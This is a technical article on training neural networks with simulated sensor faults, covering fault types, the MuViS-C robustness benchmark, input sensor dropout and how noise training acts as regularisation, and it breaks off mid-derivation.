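# Training Neural Networks on Simulated Sensor Faults: What It Protects Against and What It Costs

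## Sensor faults and the damage they do to a trained network

Fault augmentation is a way to train neural networks that take sensor readings as input. An engineer simulates broken sensors in the training data, for example by setting all the readings of one sensor to zero, and leaves the correct answers unchanged. This is meant to keep the network's answers usable when a real sensor breaks. Such networks estimate the charge left in a battery, the temperature of a tyre or the heart rate of someone wearing a wristband, and people or machines often act on these estimates without checking the raw readings. The method's value depends first on how sensors fail and how badly an unprepared network performs when they do.

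### How a network turns readings into a prediction

Many of these networks act as virtual sensors, estimating a quantity that is hard to measure from ones that are easy to measure. Other networks forecast the next few hours from the last few days. In both cases the input is a window of the last $T$ readings from each of $C$ sensors, arranged as a table with $T$ rows and $C$ columns. Each column holds the readings from one sensor and is called a channel. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a heart-rate task in which a wristband supplies 6 channels over 512 time steps, so the network estimates the pulse, in beats per minute, from 3,072 numbers.

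Training starts from $N$ example windows $X_i$ with known answers $y_i$. An optimiser adjusts the network's internal weights $\theta$ in small steps, so as to make the average squared error over the examples as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(X_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

If every sensor worked normally while the engineers recorded the examples (clean data), broken sensors contribute nothing to this sum. The network's response to a broken sensor is then a by-product of how it learned to handle working ones.

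Before training, engineers normalise each channel by replacing every reading $x$ with $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training data. Each channel then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a thermometer that averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 35 becomes 3. Because degrees, volts and metres per second now share one scale, an engineer can simulate a comparable fault on any channel. Setting a normalised channel to zero is the same as replacing its readings with their training average, which is called mean replacement.

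### The ways a sensor can fail

A sensor fault is an error in the reading while the thing measured behaves normally. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) sorts the failures of eight common sensor designs into five categories: bias (a constant offset), drift (an offset that changes with time), scaling (the signal is too large or too small by some factor), noise, and hard faults (the output sticks at one value). The categories describe the effect on the readings, and quite different physical events can produce the same effect.

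A thermocouple, which measures temperature through the voltage between two metals, develops a bias when its bond to the surface degrades, and it drifts after long exposure to heat. Resistance thermometers can drift by several degrees a year. In a piezoelectric sensor, a crystal generates a voltage under stress. If the crystal comes loose from its mounting, less stress reaches it and the signal shrinks. Stray magnetic fields add noise to some position sensors. Worn lead wires cause intermittent faults, which Balaban and colleagues rate as the hardest to track.

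Brandt and colleagues used this vocabulary to define ten fault types, each with an exact formula. In the table below, $x_t$ is the normalised reading at time step $t$, counted from 0 to $T-1$; $s$ is the severity, from 0 to 1; and $k=3$ sets the largest disturbance at three standard deviations, a common threshold for anomalies.

| Fault type | Faulty reading at step $t$ | Effect at $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
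| Bias | $x_t+sk$ | constant offset of 3 |
| Linear drift | $x_t+sk\,\frac{t}{T-1}$ | offset grows evenly from 0 to 3 |
| Non-linear drift | $x_t+sk\left(\frac{t}{T-1}\right)^2$ | offset grows from 0 to 3, mostly late |
| Scaling | $x_t\,(1+s(k-1))$ | distance from the mean triples |
| Time-varying scaling | $x_t\left(1+s(k-1)\frac{t}{T-1}\right)$ | factor grows from 1 to 3 |
| Noise | $x_t+\varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,(sk)^2)$ | random error with standard deviation 3 |
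| Outliers | $x_t+\delta_t$ with probability $0.3s$, otherwise $x_t$; $\delta_t$ uniform on $[-3,3]$ | spikes at about 30% of steps |
| Hard trimming | readings beyond $\pm h$ become $\pm h$, where $h=(1-s)k$ | whole channel at 0 |
| Soft trimming | the part of a reading beyond $\pm h$ shrinks to 40% | every reading shrinks to 40% |
| Hard fault | $sk$ | stuck at 3 |

These formulas simplify real faults. Balaban and colleagues define a noise fault as random values in place of the signal, whereas the formula here adds random values to the signal. Scaling a normalised channel also differs from scaling the sensor's raw readings. If the thermometer from the example above reads 50 per cent too high, its fluctuations grow by half, but its average also rises from 20 to 30 degrees, so the normalised channel shows a scaling fault plus a bias of 2. A drift that takes months looks like a bias within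 a window of a few minutes.

The table omits two families of faults, missing data and timing errors. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulate both in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. Their missing-data fault is a gap that covers up to half of the window in all channels at once. In a timing error, the values are genuine but belong to another moment. The faulty reading at step $t$ is $x_{\tau(t)}$, where $\tau(t)$ is the wrong time. In a time stretch, the signal runs up to five times too slowly for half of the window. In a time compression, it runs up to ten times too fast, and copies of the last value fill the rest. Late records, poor timestamps and unsynchronized clocks cause such errors in industrial plants.

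### How often faults occur

Field data on sensor faults are scarce. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (*Sensor Faults*, 2010) searched the records of four wireless sensor networks for spikes, stretches of noise and constant readings. Across 64 outdoor weather stations over six months, roughly 0.01 per cent of the temperature samples were faulty, all of them spikes. At a laboratory in Berkeley the share was 20 to 25 per cent, because the batteries of the 54 sensor units ran down at about the same time, spoiling the last days' readings. On a lake with nine measuring buoys, a defective converter board corrupted 15 to 35 per cent of the samples at the buoys it affected. The fourth network, on an island off the American coast, had infrequent but very large spikes.

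Missing readings were more common than wrong ones in two of the four deployments. In Berkeley, only half of the samples reached the base station. On the island, each of the 15 units that Sharma and colleagues studied lost more than 60 per cent of its samples on at least 18 days.

Sharma and colleagues warn that four deployments cannot establish a general fault rate. Their count also leaves out faults such as constant offsets. A thermometer with a constant offset still shows warm afternoons and cool nights, so their search could not find the fault without a reference measurement. Engineers who want to train networks against faults therefore have few recorded examples, which is the practical reason for simulating them.

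### Why a clean-trained network goes wrong

Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, describe the problem as a shift in distribution, in which a faulty sensor makes the data in use differ from the training data. Sometimes the shift is visible in one channel, as when a reading is far above any recorded before. More often, it shows only in the combination of readings. Suppose two thermometers on the same motor never differ by more than a degree in the training data. If one now reads 15 degrees too high, each value may be ordinary on its own, but the training data contain no such pair.

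A small calculation shows how training on clean data makes this harmful. Suppose the two thermometers have independent random errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 degrees, and a model estimates the motor's temperature as a weighted average of their readings. The weights that minimise squared error are 0.9 for the precise thermometer and 0.1 for the other, which give a typical error of just under 0.1 degrees. If the precise thermometer then develops a bias of 3 degrees, the estimate moves by 2.7 degrees, nearly thirty times the usual error. Equal weights would have limited the shift to 1.5 degrees, but training would not have selected them because they are less accurate on clean data. A deep network is far more complicated, but training also pushes it to rely on whichever channels were reliable in the recordings.

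A missing reading is easy to notice because the software receives an error marker or nothing at all. It can then substitute the average, ignore the channel or raise an alarm. A wrong but plausible reading triggers none of these responses. Balaban and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise four sensor faults and two mechanical faults in an electric actuator, and it often missed small biases because they resembled normal data. Temperature readings were also hard to interpret. A jammed or worn bearing screw heats the actuator, so an unusually high reading may be a sensor fault or may be correct. A network that discounted every unusual reading would be protected from some sensor faults but would miss the events it is meant to detect.

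### Measuring the damage: MuViS-C

Brandt and colleagues built a benchmark, MuViS-C, to measure how much accuracy virtual sensors lose when an input channel is faulty. It has nine datasets from six fields: two on air pollution in Beijing, three from race cars, and one each on battery charge, heart rate, tyre temperature and a simulated chemical plant. They have between 6 and 33 channels. Each test applies one of the ten fault types to one channel, at one of 20 severities from 0.05 to 1, and leaves the other channels clean. For the chemical plant, which has 33 channels, that makes 6,600 conditions for each model.

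For every condition they record the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Relative degradation is the average of these errors divided by the error on clean data:

$$\text{relative degradation}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D|\,|C|\,|S|}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{s\in S}\text{RMSE}_{d,c,s}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of fault types, $C$ the set of channels and $S$ the set of severities. A value of 1 means no loss, and a value of 2 means the error doubled. Restricting the sum to one fault type gives the relative degradation for that type. Windmann and colleagues use the same kind of ratio but with squared errors, so a value of 2 in their results corresponds to about 1.4 here.

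The test covered nine models. Four are neural networks with ordinary training, each built on a different principle. They are ModernTCN (convolution), xLSTM-Mixer (recurrence), TST (attention, as in language models) and PatchTSMixer (simple layers that mix patches of the signal). Two are ensembles of decision trees, and three are versions of TST trained specifically to withstand disturbances. The table gives the geometric mean over the datasets, for all nine models and for the four ordinary networks alone.

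| Fault type | All nine models | Four ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Hard trimming | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Outliers | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Time-varying scaling | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Non-linear drift | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| Scaling | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| Noise | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| Linear drift | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Bias | 1.81 | 2.18 |
| Hard fault | 1.92 | 2.37 |
| *Mean replacement (hard fault at $s=0$)* | 1.44 | 1.69 |

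The right-hand column is the relevant one for a network without special training, because the other averages include tree ensembles and specially trained models, which lower them. On average, a single stuck sensor more than doubles the error of such a network.

The fault formulas explain part of the ranking. If a channel's readings follow a bell curve, trimming at half severity changes only the roughly 13 per cent that lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas a bias at half severity shifts every reading by 1.5 standard deviations. Bias, linear drift and non-linear drift all end at the same offset, but over the whole window bias applies the most of it and non-linear drift the least, and the damage falls in the same order. A severity of 0.5 therefore does not represent the same amount of harm for every fault type, and none of these averages accounts for how often a fault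 occurs in the field.

The last row represents an absent reading by replacing one channel with its average. This harms each of the four networks less than a bias or a stuck value does, although those faults also affect only one channel. It does more damage than outliers do, however. PatchTSMixer and xLSTM-Mixer even did better with a noisy channel than with an averaged one, presumably because a noisy signal still carries some information. A wrong reading is harder to detect than an absent one, but it does more damage only when the error is large enough.

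Averages also hide the worst cases. Brandt and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that ignores the sensors and always predicts the training average. Each of the nine models did no better than this baseline for at least one combination of fault and channel. Among the ordinary networks, xLSTM-Mixer beat the baseline for every combination on two datasets, and the other three did so on none. On tyre temperature, those three did no better than the baseline even at the lowest severity tested, 0.05. This is probably because a hard fault at that severity pins the channel close to its average and so removes all its information.

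ModernTCN had the lowest clean error on six of the nine datasets but the worst relative degradation overall, 2.11. On the battery data, its error under faults was about nine times its clean error. These ratios can mislead, because the same increase in error is a larger multiple of a small clean error. On the chemical plant data, TST degraded by only 1 per cent, but its clean error there was about 80 per cent of the baseline's, compared with 7 per cent on the battery data. On heart rate, ModernTCN's error more than doubled under faults but was still the lowest of all nine models.

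Windmann and colleagues also found that forecasters with high accuracy on clean data were not necessarily robust. On road-traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error of the seven forecasters they compared but the second-largest degradation. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model applied without further training, degraded most, so broad pretraining did not protect it there. Their ranking of faults is different, though. Noise tended to do the most harm in forecasts of a single quantity, while missing data and stuck sensors did the most harm in forecasts of every channel. With one set of electrical transformer measurements, they changed only the target, from all seven channels to oil temperature alone. At a 96-hour horizon, the worst fault for every forecaster changed from a stuck or missing signal to noise or a weakened signal. An engineer therefore needs tests on the task at hand, rather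 than a general ranking, to determine which fault to worry about most.

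## How a network is trained on simulated faults

Fault augmentation adds one step to ordinary training. Before an example window enters the network, a program may damage one or more of its channels. The correct answer, the error measure and the optimiser do not change. The engineer decides which faults to simulate, how severe they are, how long they last and what share of the examples they affect.

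### The procedure step by step

The engineer starts with a fault model, which is a list of fault types with a formula and a probability for each. In the heart-rate task, take a window of wristband readings from a moment when the pulse was 72 beats per minute. For this window the program draws a channel (skin temperature), a fault type (bias), a severity (0.5) and a duration (the whole window). It adds 1.5 to all 512 normalised temperature readings and leaves the other five channels alone. If the network answers 80, its error is 8 beats, because the pulse was still 72. The optimiser then changes the weights slightly to reduce such errors. In pseudocode:

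```
for each pass through the training data:
    for each batch of examples:
        for each example (X, y) in the batch:
            Z = temporary copy of X
            with probability q:
                draw channel c, fault type d, severity s
                draw first step a and last step b
                Z[a..b, c] = fault(d, s, Z[a..b, c])
            error = (network(Z) - y)^2
        adjust the weights to reduce the average error
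```

Over many passes, this procedure minimises

$$L_{\text{fault}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{\phi\sim P}\Bigl[\bigl(f_\theta(\phi(X_i))-y_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is a random fault, $P$ is the distribution the engineer chose, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over draws from it. With probability $1-q$ the draw leaves the window unchanged.

The choice of $q$ matters a great deal. In the example of the two thermometers on a motor, training on clean data gave the precise one a weight of 0.9. If the precise thermometer has a bias of 3 degrees, up or down, in one training example out of ten, its best weight drops to 0.09. A real bias of 3 degrees then moves the estimate by 0.27 degrees instead of 2.7, but the typical error with both thermometers working rises from just under 0.1 to 0.27 degrees. A weighted average has to use the same weights whether or not a sensor is broken,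 but a deep network can do better if it learns to recognise the fault from the other readings.

The correct answer should stay unchanged only when the simulated change affects the measurement and not the thing measured. In *RIANN*, Weber, Gühmann and Seel (2021) trained a network to estimate a motion sensor's tilt from its accelerometer and gyroscope. To simulate a sensor mounted at a different angle, they rotated all the readings and had to rotate the correct answers too. To simulate measurement errors, they added noise of random strength to each sequence and a constant random offset to each gyroscope axis. These errors did not change the object's actual motion, so the answers stayed the same. Adding the simulated errors to the rotations reduced the network's error further. However, half of the validation sequences had an artificial gyroscope offset, so the comparison favored networks trained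 with that kind of fault.

A fault's duration determines which readings the network can compare it with. If the fault starts halfway through a window, the same sensor's earlier readings are healthy and the jump is a clue, but if it lasts the whole window, the only evidence comes from the other channels. All ten test faults in MuViS-C affect the whole window, though one of the training methods that Brandt and colleagues tested corrupts stretches of random length.

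Engineers also need faulty validation data to choose the severities and $q$. On clean validation data, weaker simulated faults tend to score better, so an automatic search would weaken them until they had little effect. Brandt and colleagues ran into this problem with adversarial training, a related method that calculates a harmful disturbance for each example. They minimised $\text{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}/R$ instead of the clean error, where $R$ is the geometric mean of clean error divided by faulty error over a few sample faults. The clean error cancels out of this ratio, leaving only the geometric mean of the errors under the sample faults, although they meant it to reward both low clean error and robustness.

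### What a zero means, and what a flag adds

Many programs simulate a dead sensor by writing zeros into its channel, and the effect depends on whether they do so before or after normalisation. For the thermometer with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, a zero written before normalisation means freezing point. Normalisation turns it into −4, which is further from the average than any stuck value in the MuViS-C tests. A zero written after normalisation means 20 degrees, which is the thermometer's average reading and so looks normal.

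A network trained on normalised zeros is therefore prepared for mean replacement. If a real sensor fails and delivers a raw zero, the software has to detect this and substitute the average before the window reaches the network. Otherwise the network receives a hard fault at −4, which may never have appeared in its training data.

A normalised zero is also ambiguous, because a working thermometer can read exactly 20 degrees. This hardly matters in a window of 512 time steps, since a working sensor's signal almost never stays at one value throughout. If the input is a single snapshot, however, the network cannot distinguish a missing reading from an average one. To remove the ambiguity, the engineer gives each channel a flag, an extra input that is 1 when the reading is valid and 0 when it is missing. The training program sets the flag to 0 whenever it zeroes the channel.

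*MEOX* (2026) describes a test that measures how much such flags contribute in a network for satellite images. The program sets the readings to zero at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the locations in an image. In one condition it also marks these readings as invalid, and in the other it leaves their flags at "valid", as a faulty interface might. The readings are identical in both conditions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the flags. Some networks need neither zeros nor flags. OmniSat, another model for satellite data, learns replacement values for missing inputs, and Presto skips them. All these methods depend on software detecting that a reading is missing, so they do not cover faults such as a thermometer with a bias of 3 degrees, whose flag stays at "valid".

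### Stored copies, on-the-fly augmentation and dropout

An engineer can run the corruption step once, before training, and save the results next to the originals. These stored copies are easy to inspect and reuse, but the corruption in each is fixed. If the only corrupted copy of the heart-rate window has a bias on the temperature channel, the network trains on that same bias in every pass. On-the-fly augmentation, as in the pseudocode above, draws a new corruption each time the window is used. Over 100 passes, the same window can appear with up to 100 different faults without enlarging the stored dataset.

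Input sensor dropout is a narrow form of fault augmentation in which the only simulated fault is a channel full of zeros. It is named after ordinary dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units inside the network during training so that the remaining units cannot depend on particular units. Ordinary dropout does not simulate sensor faults, and an engineer can use it alongside fault augmentation.

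Ordinary dropout also needs a correction that input sensor dropout does not. Suppose a unit adds up four signals of size 1, and each is kept with probability $p=0.5$. The sum averages 2 during training. After training, when no signals are switched off, the sum would be 4, so the program multiplies the weights by $p$. Most current software instead divides the kept signals by $p$ during training, which has an equivalent effect.

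Placing a standard dropout layer directly on the sensor readings has two unwanted effects. The layer usually drops single readings instead of whole channels, and the network can fill a gap of one time step from the readings before and after it. With $p=0.5$, the layer also doubles every remaining reading, which a real sensor failure would not do. This doubling amounts to a scaling fault of severity 0.5 on all the working sensors.

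### Early experiments

Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018), in *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, tried two kinds of simulated fault on vehicle data from Bosch, the car-parts manufacturer. The network had to sort 4 million records, each a snapshot of 149 values, into seven classes of fuel-system health. To imitate failed sensors, they set between 20 and 140 of the standardised values to zero. To imitate noisy ones, they replaced the same numbers of values with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They chose which values to replace with noise anew for each record, because a network can learn to ignore inputs that are always noise.

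The network trained without simulated faults was accurate when 20 values were missing, but its accuracy dropped to 0.5 when 140 were missing. Always choosing the most common class, which makes up 47 per cent of the records, would score about the same. The network trained with 80 values per record set to zero had the best average accuracy across all the tests, and reached about 0.85 with 100 values missing. The network trained with 80 noisy values per record reached 0.88 when 40 values were noisy.

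Shekar's team trained separate networks on the two faults, so they could test each network on the fault it hadn't seen. Networks trained on zeros lost accuracy sooner under noise than under zeros, but they still did better than the network trained without faults. Networks trained on noise also coped well with zeros, which Shekar and colleagues attribute to the zeros among the random values. Values near zero are the most common in such draws, but an exact zero almost never occurs. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of training taught the network to spread its reliance over many inputs.

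The Bosch data make that unusually easy because the vehicle calculates some of the 149 values from sensor readings. If the program deletes values at random, a value closely related to a deleted one often remains. A real sensor failure would corrupt the reading and everything calculated from it, so the accuracies above are probably optimistic.

Bacciu and Crecchi, in *Augmenting Recurrent Neural Networks Resilience by Dropout*, extended the idea from snapshots to sequences and called the method DropIn. Each input stays on with probability $p$, and those switched off stay off for the whole sequence, because changing them midway could hide the connections between earlier and later readings. After training, they scale the weights by $p$, as in ordinary dropout. They tested $p$ at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on three types of recurrent network, which process a sequence one step at a time. One type, the echo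 state network, keeps its random internal connections and trains only its output weights.

In Bacciu and Crecchi's smallest task, four fixed radio receivers pick up the signal of a device that a person wears, and the network predicts whether that person is about to change rooms. If each input is kept with probability $p=0.8$, 41 per cent of the training sequences are complete and 41 per cent lack one input. With $p=0.3$, fewer than 1 per cent are complete and 24 per cent contain no signal. Ordinary networks were more accurate than DropIn networks when all inputs were present, but their accuracy fell to about 70 per cent when one was missing. The DropIn networks lost accuracy more gradually. Bacciu and Crecchi recommend preparing a network for the loss of no more than about 20 per cent of its inputs, which in their tests reduced accuracy on complete data only slightly.

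They also compared DropIn with stored copies in which the program had already masked some inputs, and they concluded that the two are not equivalent. The results differ from task to task:

| Task | Inputs | DropIn | Stored copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a change of room | 4 radio signals | helped all three network types | no benefit |
| Predicting whether a robot can clean a kitchen | presence sensors and robot position | helped; better than copies for two types | helped; better than DropIn for the third type, LSTM |
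| Predicting deaths in intensive care | 31 patient measurements | clear benefit only for echo state networks | no benefit |

Masking an input gives the network the same numbers whether the program does it before or during training, so the masking itself cannot explain the difference. But DropIn also drew new masks throughout training and rescaled the weights afterwards, while the stored copies had fixed masks and were used alongside the complete originals. Bacciu and Crecchi did not vary these features one at a time. The room-change task, which showed the largest difference, also had only 210 sequences, 42 of them for testing. Their experiment is a reason to prefer drawing new masks to storing a small set of fixed ones, but it does not show that input dropout differs in principle from augmentation with missing inputs.

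*Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (Shim, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a network's design can make it less sensitive to failing sensors. In one task, a network had to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from nine motion signals. In both the training and the test data, the researchers kept a third of the examples clean and replaced some of the signals in the rest with pure noise. They replaced either the same signals in every corrupted example, as would happen with a permanent defect (fixed assignment), or a new random selection in each one (random assignment).

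They compared an ordinary convolutional network with designs that calculate a weight for each sensor and can lower the weight of a bad one. In the most elaborate design, ARGate-L, small auxiliary networks each perform the task using only one sensor, and their errors guide the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent under random assignment, with noise drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

| Working channels in corrupted examples | Ordinary network | ARGate-L |
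|---|---|---|
| all 9 (no corrupted examples) | 94.1 | 96.7 |
| 8 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| 1 | 62.1 | 69.6 |

These figures include the clean third of the test set, so they understate how much the faults reduce accuracy. If the ordinary network still got 94 per cent of the clean examples right, the 62.1 per cent in the last row means it got only about 46 per cent of the corrupted ones right.

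Under fixed assignment, ARGate-L led by a wider margin, scoring 93.0 per cent against 87.7 in one setting and 89.0 against 80.6 in the other. The paper's lists of corrupted channels do not match its counts of working ones, so readers cannot tell from these two settings how accuracy depends on the number of failures. Shim and colleagues also trained networks with one or two failed channels and tested them with three to eight. The ordinary network scored 72.9 per cent and ARGate-L 77.2. Every network they tested on failures had also trained on failures, so the study supports the new design but does not measure how much the simulated faults contributed.

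### Input sensor dropout in current use

The version that later work cites comes from Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*. Their networks combine sources such as optical images, radar and weather data, and they drop each source as a whole, with all its measurements. For source $s$ with readings $X_s$, the network receives

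$$\tilde X_s=d_s\,X_s,\qquad d_s\in\{0,1\}$$

where $d_s$ is a random draw. The inputs are normalised, and there is no rescaling. All examples in a batch share one pattern of missing sources, and the next batch gets a new one.

The paper is unclear about whether the ratio $r$ is the chance of keeping a source or of dropping it. In the formula, $r$ is the chance that $d_s=1$, which would be the chance of keeping a source. But Mena and colleagues call $r$ the dropout ratio and report that raising it tends to reduce accuracy when all sensors are present, which fits only if $r$ is the chance of dropping a source. They also offer a "no ratio" version, in which the program lists every possible pattern of available sources and picks one at random.

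They tested both versions on three tasks and compared them with the same kind of network without sensor dropout. The table shows how well each network did with no sensor missing. The crop score is F1, which is 1 for perfect classification. The other two scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the network explains.

| Task | Best dropout ratio | No sensor dropout | Best ratio | No ratio |
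|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop type | 60% | 0.648 | 0.598 | 0.611 |
| Moisture in vegetation | 25% | 0.714 | 0.655 | 0.545 |
| Fine dust in five Chinese cities | 45% | 0.917 | 0.525 | 0.496 |

The loss on the dust data is severe. Mena and colleagues suspect that the networks concentrated on incomplete inputs because the complete set is only one pattern among many. The dust data have three sources, which give $2^3-1=7$ patterns with at least one source present, so the no-ratio version uses complete data in about one batch in seven.

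In return, sensor dropout made the networks less sensitive to missing sources on all three tasks. The main measure of this is $\exp(1-E_{\text{miss}}/E_{\text{full}})$, capped at 1, where $E_{\text{miss}}$ and $E_{\text{full}}$ are the errors with and without missing sensors. It gives higher scores to networks that already do poorly on complete data, because a large $E_{\text{full}}$ keeps the ratio small. This effect does not fully explain the benefit, because the networks with sensor dropout also had the best $R^2$ on the moisture and dust tasks when sensors were missing. On crop types, averaging the predictions of separate single-source networks worked better.

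Training can also drop whole sensors deeper in the network. *On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (2025) compares zeroing inputs with a model that processes each source separately, then masks out the missing ones when it combines them. That model needs no placeholder value for a missing sensor.

Brandt and colleagues adopted input sensor dropout as one of the three protective methods in MuViS-C, and their paper describes it in two ways. In one passage, the program keeps one of the $2^C-1$ non-empty sets of channels for each example, chosen with equal probability, and zeroes the rest. In another, it zeroes each channel independently with a fixed probability, which the paper does not give. Liao treats these as two separate models of failure in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation Under Sensor Failures*.

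If each channel is zeroed independently with probability one half, every set of channels is equally likely, so the procedure is almost identical to the equal draw. The only difference is that independent zeroing occasionally removes all the channels. With any other probability, the two procedures train on different data. The table compares the equal draw with independent zeroing at 10 per cent, a value chosen here only for illustration.

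| Channels and method | All channels present | Exactly one missing | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, equal draw | 1.6% | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| 6, independent at 10% | 53% | 35% | 0.6 |
| 33, equal draw | 1 in 8.6 billion | 1 in 260 million | 16.5 |
| 33, independent at 10% | 3.1% | 11% | 3.3 |

On the 33-channel chemical plant data, the network processes roughly 22 million windows in 100 passes through the training set. Under the equal draw, almost certainly none of these would be complete, and probably none would be missing just one channel. MuViS-C tests exactly these two conditions. The network's clean error on that dataset was still the same as the ordinary TST's, but the ordinary TST was already weak there. An engineer who expects sensors to fail one at a time can avoid the problem by first drawing the number of dead channels, mostly zero or one, and then choosing which channels.

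## Why training on perturbed copies can improve generalisation

Engineers simulate faults to improve robustness, which is accuracy when a sensor is faulty. This training also changes generalisation, which is accuracy on new clean data, and it can improve one while worsening the other. A network generalises badly when it overfits, learning accidental patterns in its training examples along with the real ones. Random disturbances make accidental patterns harder to learn, so training on simulated faults can improve a network even if no sensor ever fails. For small noise and for zeroed channels, a short calculation shows how this works and when it makes generalisation worse.

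### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Take one window $x$ with correct answer $y$, and add to each reading $x_j$ an independent random error $\varepsilon_j$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are small, a Taylor expansion gives the network's new output:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\sum_j\varepsilon_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}+\frac12\sum_{j,k}\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}$$

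The slope $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the change in the output per unit change in reading $j$. The second derivatives describe how the slopes themselves change. Now subtract $y$, square the result and average over the random errors. Each $\varepsilon_j$ averages to zero, and so does the product of two different errors, but $\varepsilon_j^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. Up to terms of order $\sigma^2$, this leaves

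$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\bigr]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2+\sigma^2(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

Here $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes, and $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_j^2$. The noise adds a penalty on sensitivity, $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, to the ordinary squared error. A network usually needs steep slopes to fit every training example exactly, including its accidental details, and steep slopes increase the penalty.

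The remaining curvature term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it makes no difference at the minimum. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising the squared error makes $f(x)$ equal to the average of all the answers that occur with $x$. Small noise shifts this solution only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the answers, $f(x)-y$ is therefore also of order $\sigma^2$, which makes the curvature term of order $\sigma^4$. Individual errors can still be large, as long as they cancel out on average. (Bishop's printed formula gives the curvature term half the weight it has here, but this does not affect his argument.)

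Training with weak noise is equivalent to training on clean data with a sensitivity penalty. This is a form of regularisation, which means any method that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The result assumes small noise and unlimited data, so it does not cover an offset of three standard deviations, and real datasets do not fully meet its assumptions. In a linear model, however, the slopes are constant and the curvature is zero, so the equivalence is exact for noise of any strength. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that training a linear model with noise amounts to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises the sum of the squared weights.

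The two thermometers on a motor show the penalty's effect. Training on clean data gave them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the program adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree to both during training, the best weighted average has weights of 0.52 and 0.48. A bias of 3 degrees on the precise thermometer then moves the estimate by 1.6 degrees instead of 2.7. But the typical error with both thermometers working rises from just under 0.1 to 0.15 degrees. Robustness improves, but generalisation gets worse because the original weights were already the best for clean data, so there was no overfitting to correct.

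### How much noise is too much

Noise improves generalisation when it removes more accidental sensitivity than real sensitivity. Suppose a linear model has one normalised reading $x$, and the answer is $0.5x$ plus a random error with variance 1. The model has to learn the weight 0.5 from $N$ examples. Training with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the ordinary least-squares weight divided by $1+\sigma^2$. On new clean data, the expected squared error above that of the true weight is

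$$0.25\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\right)^2+\frac{1}{N(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

The term with 0.25 comes from shrinking the weight below its true value. The term with $N$ comes from chance variation in the training examples, and adding noise reduces it.

| Noise variance in training | Avoidable error, 10 examples | Avoidable error, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
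| 9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best noise variance in this model is $4/N$, which is 0.4 for ten examples and 0.004 for a thousand. Noise of variance 0.4 reduces the avoidable error by 29 per cent with ten examples but makes it about 21 times as large with a thousand. The noise fault at full severity in MuViS-C has a variance of 9, and applying it to every example increases the error at both dataset sizes. An engineer who wants better generalisation needs weak noise, and less of it as the dataset grows, but one preparing a network for broken sensors has to simulate faults as strong as the real ones, however large the dataset is.

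Dropout shows a similar dependence on the amount of data. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from between 100 and 50,000 examples, keeping each input with probability 0.8 and each hidden unit with probability 0.5. With 100 or 500 examples, dropout brought no improvement, because the networks could memorise the examples even with units dropped. The benefit grew with the dataset up to a point and then declined. It was also smaller on more than 200,000 news articles than on image and speech data, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that overfitting was not a serious problem with so many examples. All these networks were tested on complete inputs, so the results measure generalisation and not robustness.

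### Zeroing in a linear model

For zeroed inputs, a linear model allows an exact calculation without assuming a small disturbance. The model's estimate is $\sum_j w_jx_j$, and the program keeps each reading with probability $p$ and otherwise sets it to zero. On average over these draws, the estimate is $p\sum_j w_jx_j$. Each reading contributes a variance of $p(1-p)w_j^2x_j^2$. Because an expected squared error is the squared error of the average estimate plus the variance, the expected loss is

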